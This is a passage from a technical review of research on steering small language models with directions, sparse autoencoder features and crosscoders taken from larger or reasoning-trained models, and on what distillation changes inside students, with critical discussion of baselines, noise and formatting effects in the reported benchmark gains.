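A stronger source model barely helped here either. The researchers steered Qwen3-4B with a direction from Nemotron-Cascade-8B, a reasoning model that averages 62.9 on the four tests, compared with 49.6 for the ordinary post-trained 8B model. With this direction, the 4B model scored less than a point higher than in the table.

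General directions did better when transferred to a larger model. One from Qwen3-4B raised the 14B base model's average by 6.4 points and its AGIEval Math score to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. This is one of the paper's headline results, but the comparison is weak. The post-trained 14B model scored below the post-trained 4B model on all four tests, which suggests that the set-up lowered its scores. This may be because the researchers ran the post-trained models without the chat formatting used in their training.

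Test-task directions did better in about 70% of the clear comparisons when transferred to a smaller model, and general directions did better in about 70% when transferred to a larger one. The researchers suggest that a small target model needs a direction that closely matches the task because its mechanisms differ from the source's, while a large target benefits more from a direction based on plenty of data. Alternatively, test-task directions may help small models partly by making them answer in the format the test expects. Steering did make the models format their answers more consistently, and base models larger than 7B rarely had formatting problems without it.

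Steered models also began many answers with the same few phrases, such as "To solve the" and "Step 1:", while the base models' openings varied more. Balasubramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that steering, like post-training, pushes a model towards lines of reasoning that were already likely to succeed. If so, starting the model's answer with one of these phrases might produce some of the same gain, but the study did not include this baseline.

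### Using the larger model's activations on each question

UNLOCK adds the same direction whatever the question. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, came closer to the idea of putting the large model's thoughts into the small one. For each question, they ran the large model, mapped its activation at the last token into the small model's space, and blended the two:

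new activation = (1 − α) × small model's activation + α × mapped activation

They tested 20 pairs, with large models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and small ones of 1 to 3.8 billion. They then looked only at questions that the large model got right and the small one got wrong. On GSM8K, the blending corrected between 8.5% and 43.3% of these, with an average of 25.5%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. Each is the best result from 128 combinations of layers and strengths. The score also counts only questions that the small model originally got wrong, so blending could have spoiled as many answers as it fixed. A small model that gets a problem wrong will sometimes get it right after any small disturbance, so the experiment needed a random direction as a control.

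Some details also suggest that the large model's solution wasn't what helped. A strength of 0.25 was nearly always best on GSM8K, and at 0.8 or above the method corrected nothing. An inaccurate map could explain this, although on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, more accurate maps didn't correct more answers. The 70B model was also a worse source there than an 8B model from the same family, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to the loss of dimensions and to running the 70B model at low numerical precision. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would save little computation, because the large model has to process every question before the small one can answer.

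*ExpertSteer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) returns to fixed vectors and takes them from an expert model, which can be a specialist or simply a larger model. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that the method consistently beats earlier steering methods. With vectors from the specialist Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 86.8% to 88.4% on GSM8K. These two models are about the same size, so this result tests steering from a differently trained model rather than a larger one.

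It is also unclear why ExpertSteer should work between unrelated models. It converts vectors to the target's length with an encoder trained only to compress the expert's activations so that a decoder can rebuild them. The encoder isn't trained on the target's activations, so there is no reason to expect a direction that represents mathematics in the expert to represent it in the target. The gains might come instead from trying many layers and strengths on development questions and keeping the best.

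### Whether SAE features would do better

Steering with SAE features at fixed strengths also adds a fixed direction. If Gemma 2 2B can't do the calculations that a direction is meant to trigger, building the direction from SAE features won't help. UNLOCK's weak results on small models are therefore some evidence against this simple kind of feature transfer.

SAE features might still give a cleaner direction than an average, which can include irrelevant differences. They would also let researchers switch on different features at different tokens. The hopeful argument requires this, whereas UNLOCK applies the same push at every token.

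Research on single models gives some support to both ideas. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that steering with SAE features produced step-by-step mathematics more reliably than steering with a difference between average activations. At constant strength, though, SAE steering often made the model repeat words or give wrong answers. Reducing the strength as the model wrote worked better, so timing may matter as well as the choice of features.

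The known gains from steering a small model with its own features are modest. In *CorrSteer* (2025), SAE features raised Gemma 2 2B's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 52.2% to 55.7%. The researchers had chosen those features for a different test, MMLU-Pro, and attribute the transfer partly to the shared multiple-choice format, so some of the improvement may come from handling the format better. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered six models from 0.6B to 70B with reasoning features, but found the features separately in each model and transferred none between models.

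The closest method to a real transfer of features comes from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). It starts with a steering vector in model A and finds the shared crosscoder features whose directions in A are most similar to it. It then averages the same features' directions in model B, weighted by those similarities. If the two best matches have cosines of 0.8 and 0.4, the new vector is

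v_B = (0.8 d₁,B + 0.4 d₂,B) ÷ 1.2

By design, the method leaves out features that only one model has. It could help activate a feature that the small model shares with the large one, but it can't transfer a feature that the small model lacks.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have moved SAE features from a larger model to a smaller one and measured whether the smaller model became more capable. Bello and colleagues worked mainly with ordinary steering vectors, which they moved from small models to larger ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) used small models' features to predict what larger models would do, which doesn't make the small models more capable.

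A shared dictionary would be a good starting point for the missing experiment, because researchers could record a large model's features as it solves a problem and set the same features in a small model, token by token. In the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained, one model's feature strengths explained about 75% of the variance in another's activations, provided that the active features were chosen using all the models. This was better than the best affine map on each of the 12 ordered pairs of models. Their dictionary does not span models of different sizes, so researchers would first need one that does.

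## Steering a base model with a reasoning model's features

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrid models in which the steering varies by token, unlike in UNLOCK. A base model writes the answer, a reasoning model's SAE features determine which kind of reasoning step should come next, and a steering vector pushes the base model to take it. The two models in each pair are the same size, so the experiments concern a gap in training rather than size. Venhoff and colleagues wanted to find out whether reasoning training gives a model new skills or teaches it when to use the ones it has.

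### Sorting sentences into categories

The SAEs in this study have 5 to 15 features that describe whole sentences, whereas most SAEs have thousands that describe single tokens. With so few features, an SAE mostly sorts sentences into groups. The researchers collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on MMLU-Pro questions and averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence. They then trained a TopK SAE on these averages, with at most three features active per sentence.

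A language model read examples from each group and wrote a title and description for it. The ten categories for the smallest reasoning model include "Stating Known Equations", "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" and "Answer Declarations". A second language model scored each set of categories on how reliably it could use the category descriptions to sort sentences, how well the sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were.

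The researchers had also tried to measure how distinct the features were by comparing their directions, but the cosine similarities were close to 1 whatever the settings. Steering with such similar directions would probably have had much the same effect for every category. The SAE therefore supplies only the categories, and the steering vectors are trained separately.

### Training a vector for each category

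The base model reads a solution that the reasoning model wrote. Wherever the base model's top guess for the next token differs from what the reasoning model wrote, the SAE assigns the position to a category. Training then adjusts that category's vector v to make the reasoning model's token more likely:

new activation = h + α(h) × v

loss = −log P(reasoning model's token | text so far, steering)

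Here h is the base model's activation at one layer, and a small neural network calculates the strength α(h) from h. The base model's weights stay fixed. The 9,794 training questions are mostly about mathematics and science and don't include the test problems.

This is closer to distillation than to the transfers in the previous section, because the vectors are trained on the reasoning model's text. The strength network also has far more trainable parameters than the vectors. For a model with a hidden size of 1,536, each vector has 1,536 parameters, while the network's first layer has about 786,000.

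Results varied noticeably between training runs, so for each pair the researchers trained three sets of vectors from different seeds. They kept the set that recovered the largest share of the gap on 788 questions separate from the test questions. A single run would probably score somewhat lower than the reported results.

### How the hybrid writes an answer

As the base model writes, the reasoning model processes the same text, and its SAE shows which category is most active. The method steers the base model on only a minority of tokens, applying that category's vector before the model writes the token.

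One problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 whenever x is between 0 and 1. A 32B hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17. It didn't prove that 17 is the maximum, but the test checks only the final answer. The base model got the problem wrong without steering. About 12% of the hybrid's tokens were steered, mostly towards calculating and breaking down the problem.

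### Results for nine pairs

The reasoning models came from three kinds of training. Four are Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, which learned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Four are DeepSeek models distilled from R1. The last, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, had a mixture of both kinds of training. The table shows the average percentage of tokens that received steering:

| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
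|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | ORZ 0.5B | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ORZ 1.5B | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ORZ 7B | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | ORZ 32B | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | R1-Distill 1.5B | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill 8B | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | R1-Distill 14B | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1-Distill 32B | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ 32B | 28.6 | 22.7 |

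MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems from MATH. A third test used another 1,000 problems from the same collection.

Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for distilled ones. The distilled pairs received more steering, so a lack of steering can't explain their poor results.

The second average seems to include QwQ. The four distilled pairs alone average 8.5%, which implies that QwQ recovered about a fifth of its gap. An earlier abstract by Venhoff and colleagues counted QwQ among the models trained by reinforcement learning. Including it there would lower that group's average to about 65%, still far above the distilled models' average.

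### How much the categories and timing contribute

Ablations from an earlier version of the paper show which parts of the method matter. That version also had a general vector, trained on whole solutions without regard to category. The scores are for Qwen2.5 32B paired with QwQ on MATH500:

| Steering | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4 |
| General vector only | 76.8 |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2 |
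| General vector and trained vectors, with categories chosen at random | 77.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |
| QwQ itself | 86.4 |

The full hybrid recovers (84.4 − 63.4) ÷ (86.4 − 63.4), or 91% of the gap. The general vector recovers 58% without information about which step should come next. Using the right vectors at the right moments adds 7 or 8 points to the score, and neither the vectors nor the timing helps much without the other.

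These differences support the method but are imprecise. In another row, the same paper reports an unsteered score of 59.4 for Qwen2.5 32B on the same test, 4 points lower than the unsteered score here.

The later version has no general vector. Its category vectors may serve the same purpose, since training could give each one the same general effect as well as one specific to its category.

### Does reinforcement learning teach when, and distillation how?

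Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones. They also found that the vectors reached a much lower training loss for models trained by reinforcement learning. They describe this as independent support, but it may simply explain the difference in scores, because poorly fitted vectors also steer badly.

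Venhoff and colleagues concede that the vector training may fall short for distilled models. If so, the base models might have the skills without the vectors being able to activate them. Some details of the experiments make this quite plausible:

- In the 14B distilled pair, 82% of the steering on MATH500 was for "Problem Restatement" and another 17% for "Metacognitive Markers". Almost none of it pushed the model towards actually solving the problem.
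- The reasoning models' training solutions stopped at 2,048 tokens. Models distilled from R1 often write more than that, so the vectors may have learned from many unfinished solutions.
- The earlier version recovered 58% of the gap on MATH500 for the 14B distilled pair and 57% for the 32B one. These figures must have come from something other than new skills in the distilled models.

However, the earlier method tried several steering strengths for each token and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore influenced the wording as well as the type of step, which may explain some of the higher recovery.

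Evidence that doesn't involve SAEs supports the claim about reinforcement learning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team generated solutions with Qwen2.5 32B but substituted a token from a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' predictions differed sharply. On AIME 2024, replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised the score from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained version. Matching a stronger trained version, which scored 44.8%, required replacing about 280 tokens. Where the predictions differed, the trained model's top-ranked token was usually among the base model's top three.

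Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, changed predictions at many more token positions. This fits the idea that distillation does more than adjust a few decisions. But it also means steering a small share of tokens would recover less of a distilled model's advantage, even if the base model had all the necessary skills.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), by Ward, Lin, Venhoff and Nanda, gives better evidence that distillation can change how a model uses a feature. They took a direction for backtracking from a base model's activations. The direction was present in both the base model and the distilled reasoning model, but adding it made only the distilled model backtrack more.

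Researchers have not yet settled whether reinforcement learning adds skills at all. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem and one correct answer is enough. This suggests that training makes good solutions more frequent without creating them. However, the survey also cites a study in which trained models found solutions that the base model never produced.

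### Fixed vectors without a reasoning model

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, found that fixed vectors recover most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. They trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning, using only whether the model's answers were correct, and left the model's weights unchanged. This requires no SAE and no second model. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, because a fixed vector pushes in the same direction at every token and should then recover little of the benefit.

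With these vectors, which contain only about 43,000 numbers, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 73.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.9% after reinforcement learning on all its weights. Once the vectors push the model towards reasoning, its existing layers must handle most of the timing. "When to reason" may therefore be partly a general tendency to work through problems, which a model can learn without a schedule of specific steps.

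The size of the gain depends on how the researchers measured the baseline. The unsteered 1.5B model scored 0.6% in this study, where an answer counted only if the model put it in a box. The same model scored 51.9% in Venhoff and colleagues' work. The vectors recover 94% of the gap from the 0.6% baseline but 81% from the 51.9% baseline, so a lot of the apparent improvement in reasoning was better formatting.

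Some steering vectors have a very simple effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and it closed more than half of the gap to full training. The vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the same gain. The UNLOCK experiments did not include a prompt-only baseline like this.

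### What this means for small models

The 0.5B hybrid recovers 83% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on GSM8K, but it answers only 43% of the questions correctly. The 0.5B reasoning model therefore scores at most 52%, which is what it would score if the base model scored zero, compared with 97% for the 32B reasoning model.

Tripling the model's size helps more than steering here. The 1.5B base model scores 51.9% without steering, 9 points above the steered 0.5B model.

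The later success with ORZ 0.5B shows that a small base model can respond well to steering, at least when the target is a model trained by reinforcement learning. In the earlier version of the study, the two smallest pairs, both with distilled reasoning models, recovered only 18% and 4% of their gaps on MATH500, and the researchers suspected that small models have less clean steering directions.

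Some of that success may come from finishing the answer properly. About a third of the steering in the 0.5B hybrid on GSM8K was for "Answer Declarations". Venhoff and colleagues also gave the base models a plain prompt that only asked them to answer the question, so that any reasoning would come from the steering. That suits a study of what training adds, but someone who wants a better small model would start with a better prompt. In the earlier version, Qwen2.5 32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt and no steering, which left almost no gap to close.

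The hybrid has to run a reasoning model of the same size alongside the base model, so it would be simpler and take less compute to let the reasoning model answer.

The design could still be useful for transfer between model sizes. The reasoning model passes on only a category, and the vectors belong to the base model, so the two models' activations don't have to match. A 32B reasoning model could therefore choose the steps for a 0.5B base model without an affine map. If that hybrid beat the one with a 0.5B reasoning model, the larger model's choices of when to use each kind of step would be useful on their own. The success of fixed vectors suggests that the improvement would be modest, and the 0.5B model would still have to carry out every step.

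### Moving reasoning features between languages

Transfer should be easiest within a single model, because the model already has the later layers that use the feature. Many models solve a problem in English but fail on it in Korean. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (August 2026) tried to close this gap with SAE features from the model's own English reasoning.

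To improve Korean, they took problems that the model got right in English and wrong in Korean, and found the strongest feature on each token of its solutions. They kept features that appeared in the English solutions but never in the Korean ones. They then discarded the more common half of these, which tend to reflect general writing patterns, along with the rarest tenth. While the model answered in Korean, they added

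α × Σ (average strength in English − average strength in Korean) × d

where the sum covers the selected features, d is each feature's direction, and the averages come from correct solutions. This adds up to one fixed steering vector, so the SAE determines what goes into the vector but not when to apply it.

The table shows the percentage of 311 MATH500 problems that the chat version of Gemma 2 9B answered correctly. The model scored 56.9% in English.

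| | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Selected features | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Random features | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |

The gains amount to 3, 10 and 11 more correct answers. In Vietnamese, random features did slightly better than the selected ones, so that gain may be unrelated to reasoning. The Korean result is more convincing because random features lowered the score.

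Suppressing the selected features while the model worked in English gave clearer evidence that they contribute to solving problems in that language. The English score fell to between 50.2% and 54.0%, depending on which language's set was suppressed, compared with about 55% when random features were suppressed.

Song and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary steering vectors, and the SAE features did better in 11 of 12 cases. This is some of the best evidence that SAE features can make a better steering vector for reasoning. However, many of the differences were small, and the features came from the same benchmarks as the test scores. Song and colleagues also don't report how well the model does when it first translates each problem into English, the obvious practical alternative.

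The features look suitable for transfer. Of the 28 selected for Korean, 25 were active in both languages, including features for quantities and equality, and they typically activated more weakly in Korean. This would be expected if the model had the right mechanisms but used them less in Korean.

Steering Gemma closed only about a quarter to a third of the average gap on the two mathematics tests, and much less on a psychology test. Qwen2.5 7B had a far larger gap in Swahili, scoring 15.2% on school-level word problems, compared with 95.2% in English. Steering raised the Swahili score to only 19.6%. The model can do the arithmetic, so it probably doesn't understand Swahili well enough to know what to calculate, and strengthening its reasoning features can't fix that.

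## Training small models with sparse autoencoders and by distillation

Unlike steering, training changes a model's weights, so it could give the model both a feature and the later computations that use it. One group of researchers has built an SAE into a small model's training. Others have used crosscoders to check whether ordinary distillation gives a student any of its teacher's features.

### Resa

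Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, describe a method called SAE-Tuning, which has two stages:

1. Run a source model on a set of questions and answers, record what the feedforward block at one middle layer produces, and train a TopK SAE to reconstruct it.
2. Freeze the SAE and insert it at the same layer of a target model, so that the later layers receive the reconstruction instead of the real activation. Then train a small set of added weights (LoRA) throughout the target.

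The data contains no worked solutions. Each example has only the final answer in the place where a reasoning model would normally write its working. The second stage minimises

loss = KL(predictions with the SAE inserted, predictions without it)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The researchers then take the SAE out, and the target runs as an ordinary model.

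The target was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The source was either the same model or a version of it with further reinforcement learning. An SAE only fits a model with the same architecture and size, so the source and target both had 1.5 billion parameters. Because the two could differ only in training, the experiment can't show whether the method would help a small model catch up with a larger one.

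Wang and colleagues tested the models on three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), MATH500, and two tests with harder scientific questions (Minerva and GPQA Diamond). These are the averages over all six:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Target before training | 41.18 |
| Target after reinforcement learning | 48.16 |
| SAE-Tuning, SAE from the reinforcement-learning model | 47.36 |
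| SAE-Tuning, SAE from the target itself | 48.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 39.00 |

The main claim is that SAE-Tuning keeps over 97% of the performance of a model trained by reinforcement learning, at less than 1/2,000 of the training cost. Training took about 20 minutes and cost about $1. However, the target model already scored 86% as high as the reinforcement-learning model before this training. SAE-Tuning closed 89% of the remaining gap with the first SAE in the table and 99% with the second. The $1 covers only this last step and excludes the cost of distilling the target model from R1.

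### Whether Resa needs its SAE

Wang and colleagues argue that the SAE is essential because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the score to 39.00. But this control changes the loss as well as removing the SAE. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to answer without reasoning first, which is likely to harm a reasoning model. SAE-Tuning only trains the model to make the same predictions with and without the SAE, not to produce the answers.

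A fairer control would keep the loss but insert an untrained component, such as an SAE with random weights. The paper's main comparisons don't include such a control, and several of its other results suggest that what the SAE has learned matters little.

The target's own activations worked as well as those of the reinforcement-learning model, although a better source should help if the SAE carries reasoning ability from the source to the target. Wang and colleagues also trained SAEs on eight checkpoints, from before reinforcement learning to 3,000 steps into it, and the scores ranged from 45.26 to 49.31 with no clear trend. They then trained the added weights inside Qwen2.5 1.5B, an ordinary base model, and attached them without further training to the R1-distilled model, which scored 47.54. They see this as evidence that reasoning ability is portable, but it could equally mean that the gain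 has little to do with reasoning features.

The choice of layer didn't matter much either. With the SAE at each of 26 layers in turn, the scores ranged from 45.48 to 49.42. Wang and colleagues counted the "reasoning features" at each layer, which are active only on the tags around the model's reasoning, and the best-scoring layer had none. They still conclude that these features help to predict performance, because both the feature counts and the scores seem to form three clusters, centred near layers 5, 15 and 23. But if the scores were the same at every layer, fitting three clusters would give similar centres, at about 6, 14.5 and 23.

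Chance could also explain much of the difference in scores. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the reported scores are all multiples of 1/30, so each model apparently had one attempt at each problem. One more correct answer on AIME adds 0.56 points to the six-test average. In one series of runs, the final score rose from 44.73 to 47.98 after the source model received a single step of reinforcement learning. One step can hardly change a model, so most of that increase is probably noise.

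The starting score may also be too low. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, tested the same untrained 1.5B model with 256 attempts at each problem, and it averaged 41.6 on the three competitions. In the Resa study, the model averaged 34.2 before training and 43.3 after training with its own SAE. Measured from 41.6, the gain on these tests falls from 9.2 points to 1.7. The two studies may have used different settings, so this isn't an exact correction, but SAE-Tuning may have improved the model much less than the Resa study reported.

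### When the student writes and the teacher scores

In the usual forms of distillation, the student learns from text that someone else wrote, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a solution and the teacher scores every token of it. If q is the student's probability for each possible next token and p is the teacher's, training lowers

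Σ q × log(q ÷ p)

at each position. The method is now common, and the developers of Qwen3 and Kimi K3 both used it.

Yu and colleagues published their study in September 2026. They trained copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, each with a different teacher. The first teacher, JustRL, was the student itself after reinforcement learning. The second was the 7B model that DeepSeek had also distilled from R1. The third, Skywork, was a 7B model with further reinforcement learning. The student started at 41.6 on the three competitions:

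| Teacher | Main difference from the student | Teacher's score | Student afterwards | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL 1.5B | Training | 60.5 | 56.6 | 80% |
| R1-Distill 7B | Size | 62.0 | 43.5 | 9% |
| Skywork 7B | Both | 71.1 | 49.4 | 26% |

This comparison of the training gap with the size gap is unusually clear. The first two teachers were about equally good, but the student gained 15 points from the teacher its own size and less than 2 from the larger one.

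The small student may be unable to do what the 7B model does. However, all three runs used the same settings and lasted only 279 steps, and the R1-Distill 7B teacher hardly changed the student's predictions. The average KL divergence between the student's predictions before and after training was 0.008, compared with 0.085 for JustRL. The student and the 7B teacher were both distilled from R1, so they may write so similarly that the teacher's scores give the student little to learn from. Longer training might have closed more of the gap.

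### Reading one student's features

To see what had changed inside the students, Yu and colleagues trained a crosscoder for each setting on middle-layer activations from the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features, with about 50 active per token.

A crosscoder adds up the input from all its models to produce one list of feature strengths, so the list doesn't show which model made a feature active. Using only one student's input doesn't solve this, because the two students' activations differ by just 7–12% of their length. Training therefore determines the sum of a feature's weights on the two students but not how that sum is divided between them. If the weights should sum to 2, for example, 1 and 1 would work almost as well as 3 and −1, but the first student's input alone would give a different result in each case.

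The solution, which Yu and colleagues call the *swap readout*, is to put the same student into both student inputs:

strengths before = encoder(old student, old student, teacher)

strengths after = encoder(new student, new student, teacher)

The total weight is now 2, no matter how the crosscoder divides it. The teacher's activation is the same in both lines, so any difference between the two lists must come from the student. The method also works for a student that was not included in the crosscoder's training.

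Its weakness is that the teacher's activation still helps determine whether a feature crosses its threshold. If most of a feature's input comes from the teacher, the feature will be active at about the same rate however much the student changes, and the readout will underestimate that change.

### What distillation changed

Yu and colleagues compared the students on about 3 million tokens of text that the crosscoders had not trained on. No feature was active at least ten times in one student and never in the other. About 15,000 features in each setting were active at least 100 times. Of these, the share whose activation rate changed by less than 20% was 98.2% with JustRL, 99.4% with R1-Distill 7B and 99.6% with Skywork.

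A feature's activation rate stays the same if it stops being active on some tokens and becomes active on an equal number of others. On an average token, about 12% of the active features changed with JustRL and 8% with the 7B teachers. So distillation changed when the students' features were active more than how often.

With JustRL, many of the largest changes were in features for words that guide reasoning. A feature for "Wait" became 35% less common, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" became 42% more common. The teacher differed from the original student by similar amounts, −34% and +52%. The teacher's and student's predictions also differed most at these points, so the student had the most to learn there.

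These results complicate Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, teaches new skills. On-policy distillation seems to behave more like reinforcement learning, perhaps because both train the model on text it generates itself.

### The features that stayed with the teachers

The two 7B teachers had some features of their own. Yu and colleagues count a model as dominating a feature if it has more than half of the total length of the feature's directions, after adjusting for hidden size. Skywork dominated 42 features and R1-Distill 7B dominated 30. If the students had picked these up, their share of the length should have risen, but it averaged 0.19 both before and after distillation, and no feature's share moved by more than 0.015.

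This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a student trained only on mathematics would be unlikely to learn most of these features anyway. Yu and colleagues' examples respond to things like film titles, religious texts, dates of web posts and place names, along with some mathematical notation.

Neither student came close to its 7B teacher. The only student that nearly matched its teacher was the same size as that teacher, which dominated no features. The study therefore supports the claim that a student can close most of a training gap without new features, but it contains no example of a student closing a size gap, with or without its teacher's features.

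### Starting with the teacher's text

Developers often fine-tune the student on some of the teacher's own solutions before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues tested this *warm-up* with a different pair, Qwen3 1.7B as a base model and a 4B teacher that had been through reinforcement learning. The warm-up used only 704 correct solutions. The scores are averages over the same three competitions, with eight attempts at each problem:

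| Training | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 0% |
| Warm-up only | 18.9 | 35% |
| On-policy distillation only | 17.6 | 30% |
| Warm-up, then on-policy distillation | 22.0 | 46% |
| Teacher | 36.3 | 100% |

The warm-up alone did about as well as on-policy distillation alone, and the two together closed less than half of the gap. The gap reflects differences in both size and training, so the table can't show which part the student closed.

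Yu and colleagues found no new features in the student after the warm-up, which suggests that the warm-up helps in some other way. The number of features that clearly belonged to the teacher also stayed about the same, at 24 before and 25 after.

The warm-up changed how often the student used its existing features. It moved them about half as far as on-policy distillation does in the direction of distillation's changes, but more than half of its effect lay in other directions. The features that changed most in those other directions concerned conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation. Some of the benefit may have come from laying out answers properly, because answers that were cut off or that the grader couldn't read counted as wrong.

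### Imposing the changes without training

Yu and colleagues then tested whether these feature changes explain the benefit of the warm-up. They took the student that had only had on-policy distillation, left its weights unchanged, and at every token added

decoder × (strengths after warm-up − strengths before warm-up)

to its residual stream at one layer. They also did the reverse, subtracting the same changes from the student that had had both kinds of training. As a control, they shuffled the changes so that each one applied to the wrong feature.

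| Student | Unmodified | With the feature changes | With shuffled changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy only, changes added | 18.6 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Warm-up and on-policy, changes subtracted | 21.9 | 19.2 | 23.4 |

Adding the changes closed most of the 3.3-point difference between the two students, and subtracting them removed most of it. The shuffled changes had neither effect. These estimates are rough because they come from only 100 problems, and the 95% interval for the 2.7-point gain is 0.5 to 6.0 points.

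This is the best available evidence for the last step of the hopeful argument, that a model with the right features active at the right moments will behave like the model those features came from. The intervention differs from token to token, unlike UNLOCK's, and the shuffled control shows that it matters which features change.

But the changes came from another student of the same size, trained from the same base model, so the later layers could already use those features without translation. The method also has no practical use, because it runs four models at once: the student before the warm-up, the student after it, the teacher and the student being modified. Anyone who has the warmed-up student could train it further instead.

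Yu and colleagues didn't compare the feature changes with the plain difference between the two students' activations at each token. If adding the plain difference worked just as well, the crosscoder would be useful for explaining the effect but not for producing it.

### Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions

Another crosscoder study seems to contradict the finding that fine-tuning adds no features. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems. One learned by reinforcement learning, rewarded only for correct final answers. The other learned to imitate correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. The researchers did this with the base models of Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, and with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already had chat training.

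Most features in the crosscoders had a share near 0.5, which means that they were common to the trained model and the original. But after fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's solutions, a substantial number had a share above 0.8 for the trained model, and some were close to 1. Reinforcement learning produced very few such features. The features specific to the fine-tuned model appeared early in training and mostly stayed, while the features that reinforcement learning changed most kept shifting.

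The fine-tuned model's new features didn't make it better than the model trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen3 4B's score on MATH500 rose from 26.0% to 68.4% with fine-tuning and to 77.0% with reinforcement learning. Its score on SciQ, a test of basic science, fell from 78.5% to 51.8% with fine-tuning but rose to 89.5% with reinforcement learning.

Differences in training may explain why Shi and colleagues found new features and Yu and colleagues didn't. Yu and colleagues' warm-up used 704 solutions from the teacher that the student would later learn from, and trained only a small set of added weights. Shi and colleagues drew on 47,000 problems, used solutions from an unrelated and stronger model, and trained all the weights, so their fine-tuning could have changed the model far more.

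The other explanation is the crosscoder. Shi and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which can shrink a shared feature's direction in one model to zero, making the feature look exclusive to the other. Minder and colleagues explain that the penalty can also make a feature in the trained model look new when the original model represents the same concept with several other features. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed a check of whether the base model lacked them.

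Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a batch of tokens and has no such penalty. Minder and colleagues found that BatchTopK largely avoids both problems and still identifies features that seem specific to the chat version of Gemma, including one for false statements by the user. Because the method can find new features in other models, their absence after the warm-up is more credible.

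The L1 penalty can't explain everything, since Shi and colleagues used it for both kinds of training and found many more model-specific features after fine-tuning. Imitating the larger model must have changed the activations more. But some of the apparently new features may be old ones that became much stronger, which would make the two studies easier to reconcile. Running a BatchTopK crosscoder on Shi and colleagues' models would be a good test of this.

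Some independent evidence suggests that distilled models acquire features. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) found crosscoder features specific to distilled reasoning models, for self-correction and for verifying an answer. The base model had a feature active on "wait", but strengthening it didn't make the model correct itself more often, so the feature probably detected only the word.

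### Features that reinforcement learning strengthens

Shi and colleagues also tried to transfer the benefit of reinforcement learning to the base model. They took questions that the trained model answered correctly and the base model didn't, and looked for features that were more active in the trained model at the last token. Fifty features in Qwen3 4B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B met the criteria on all five general tests.

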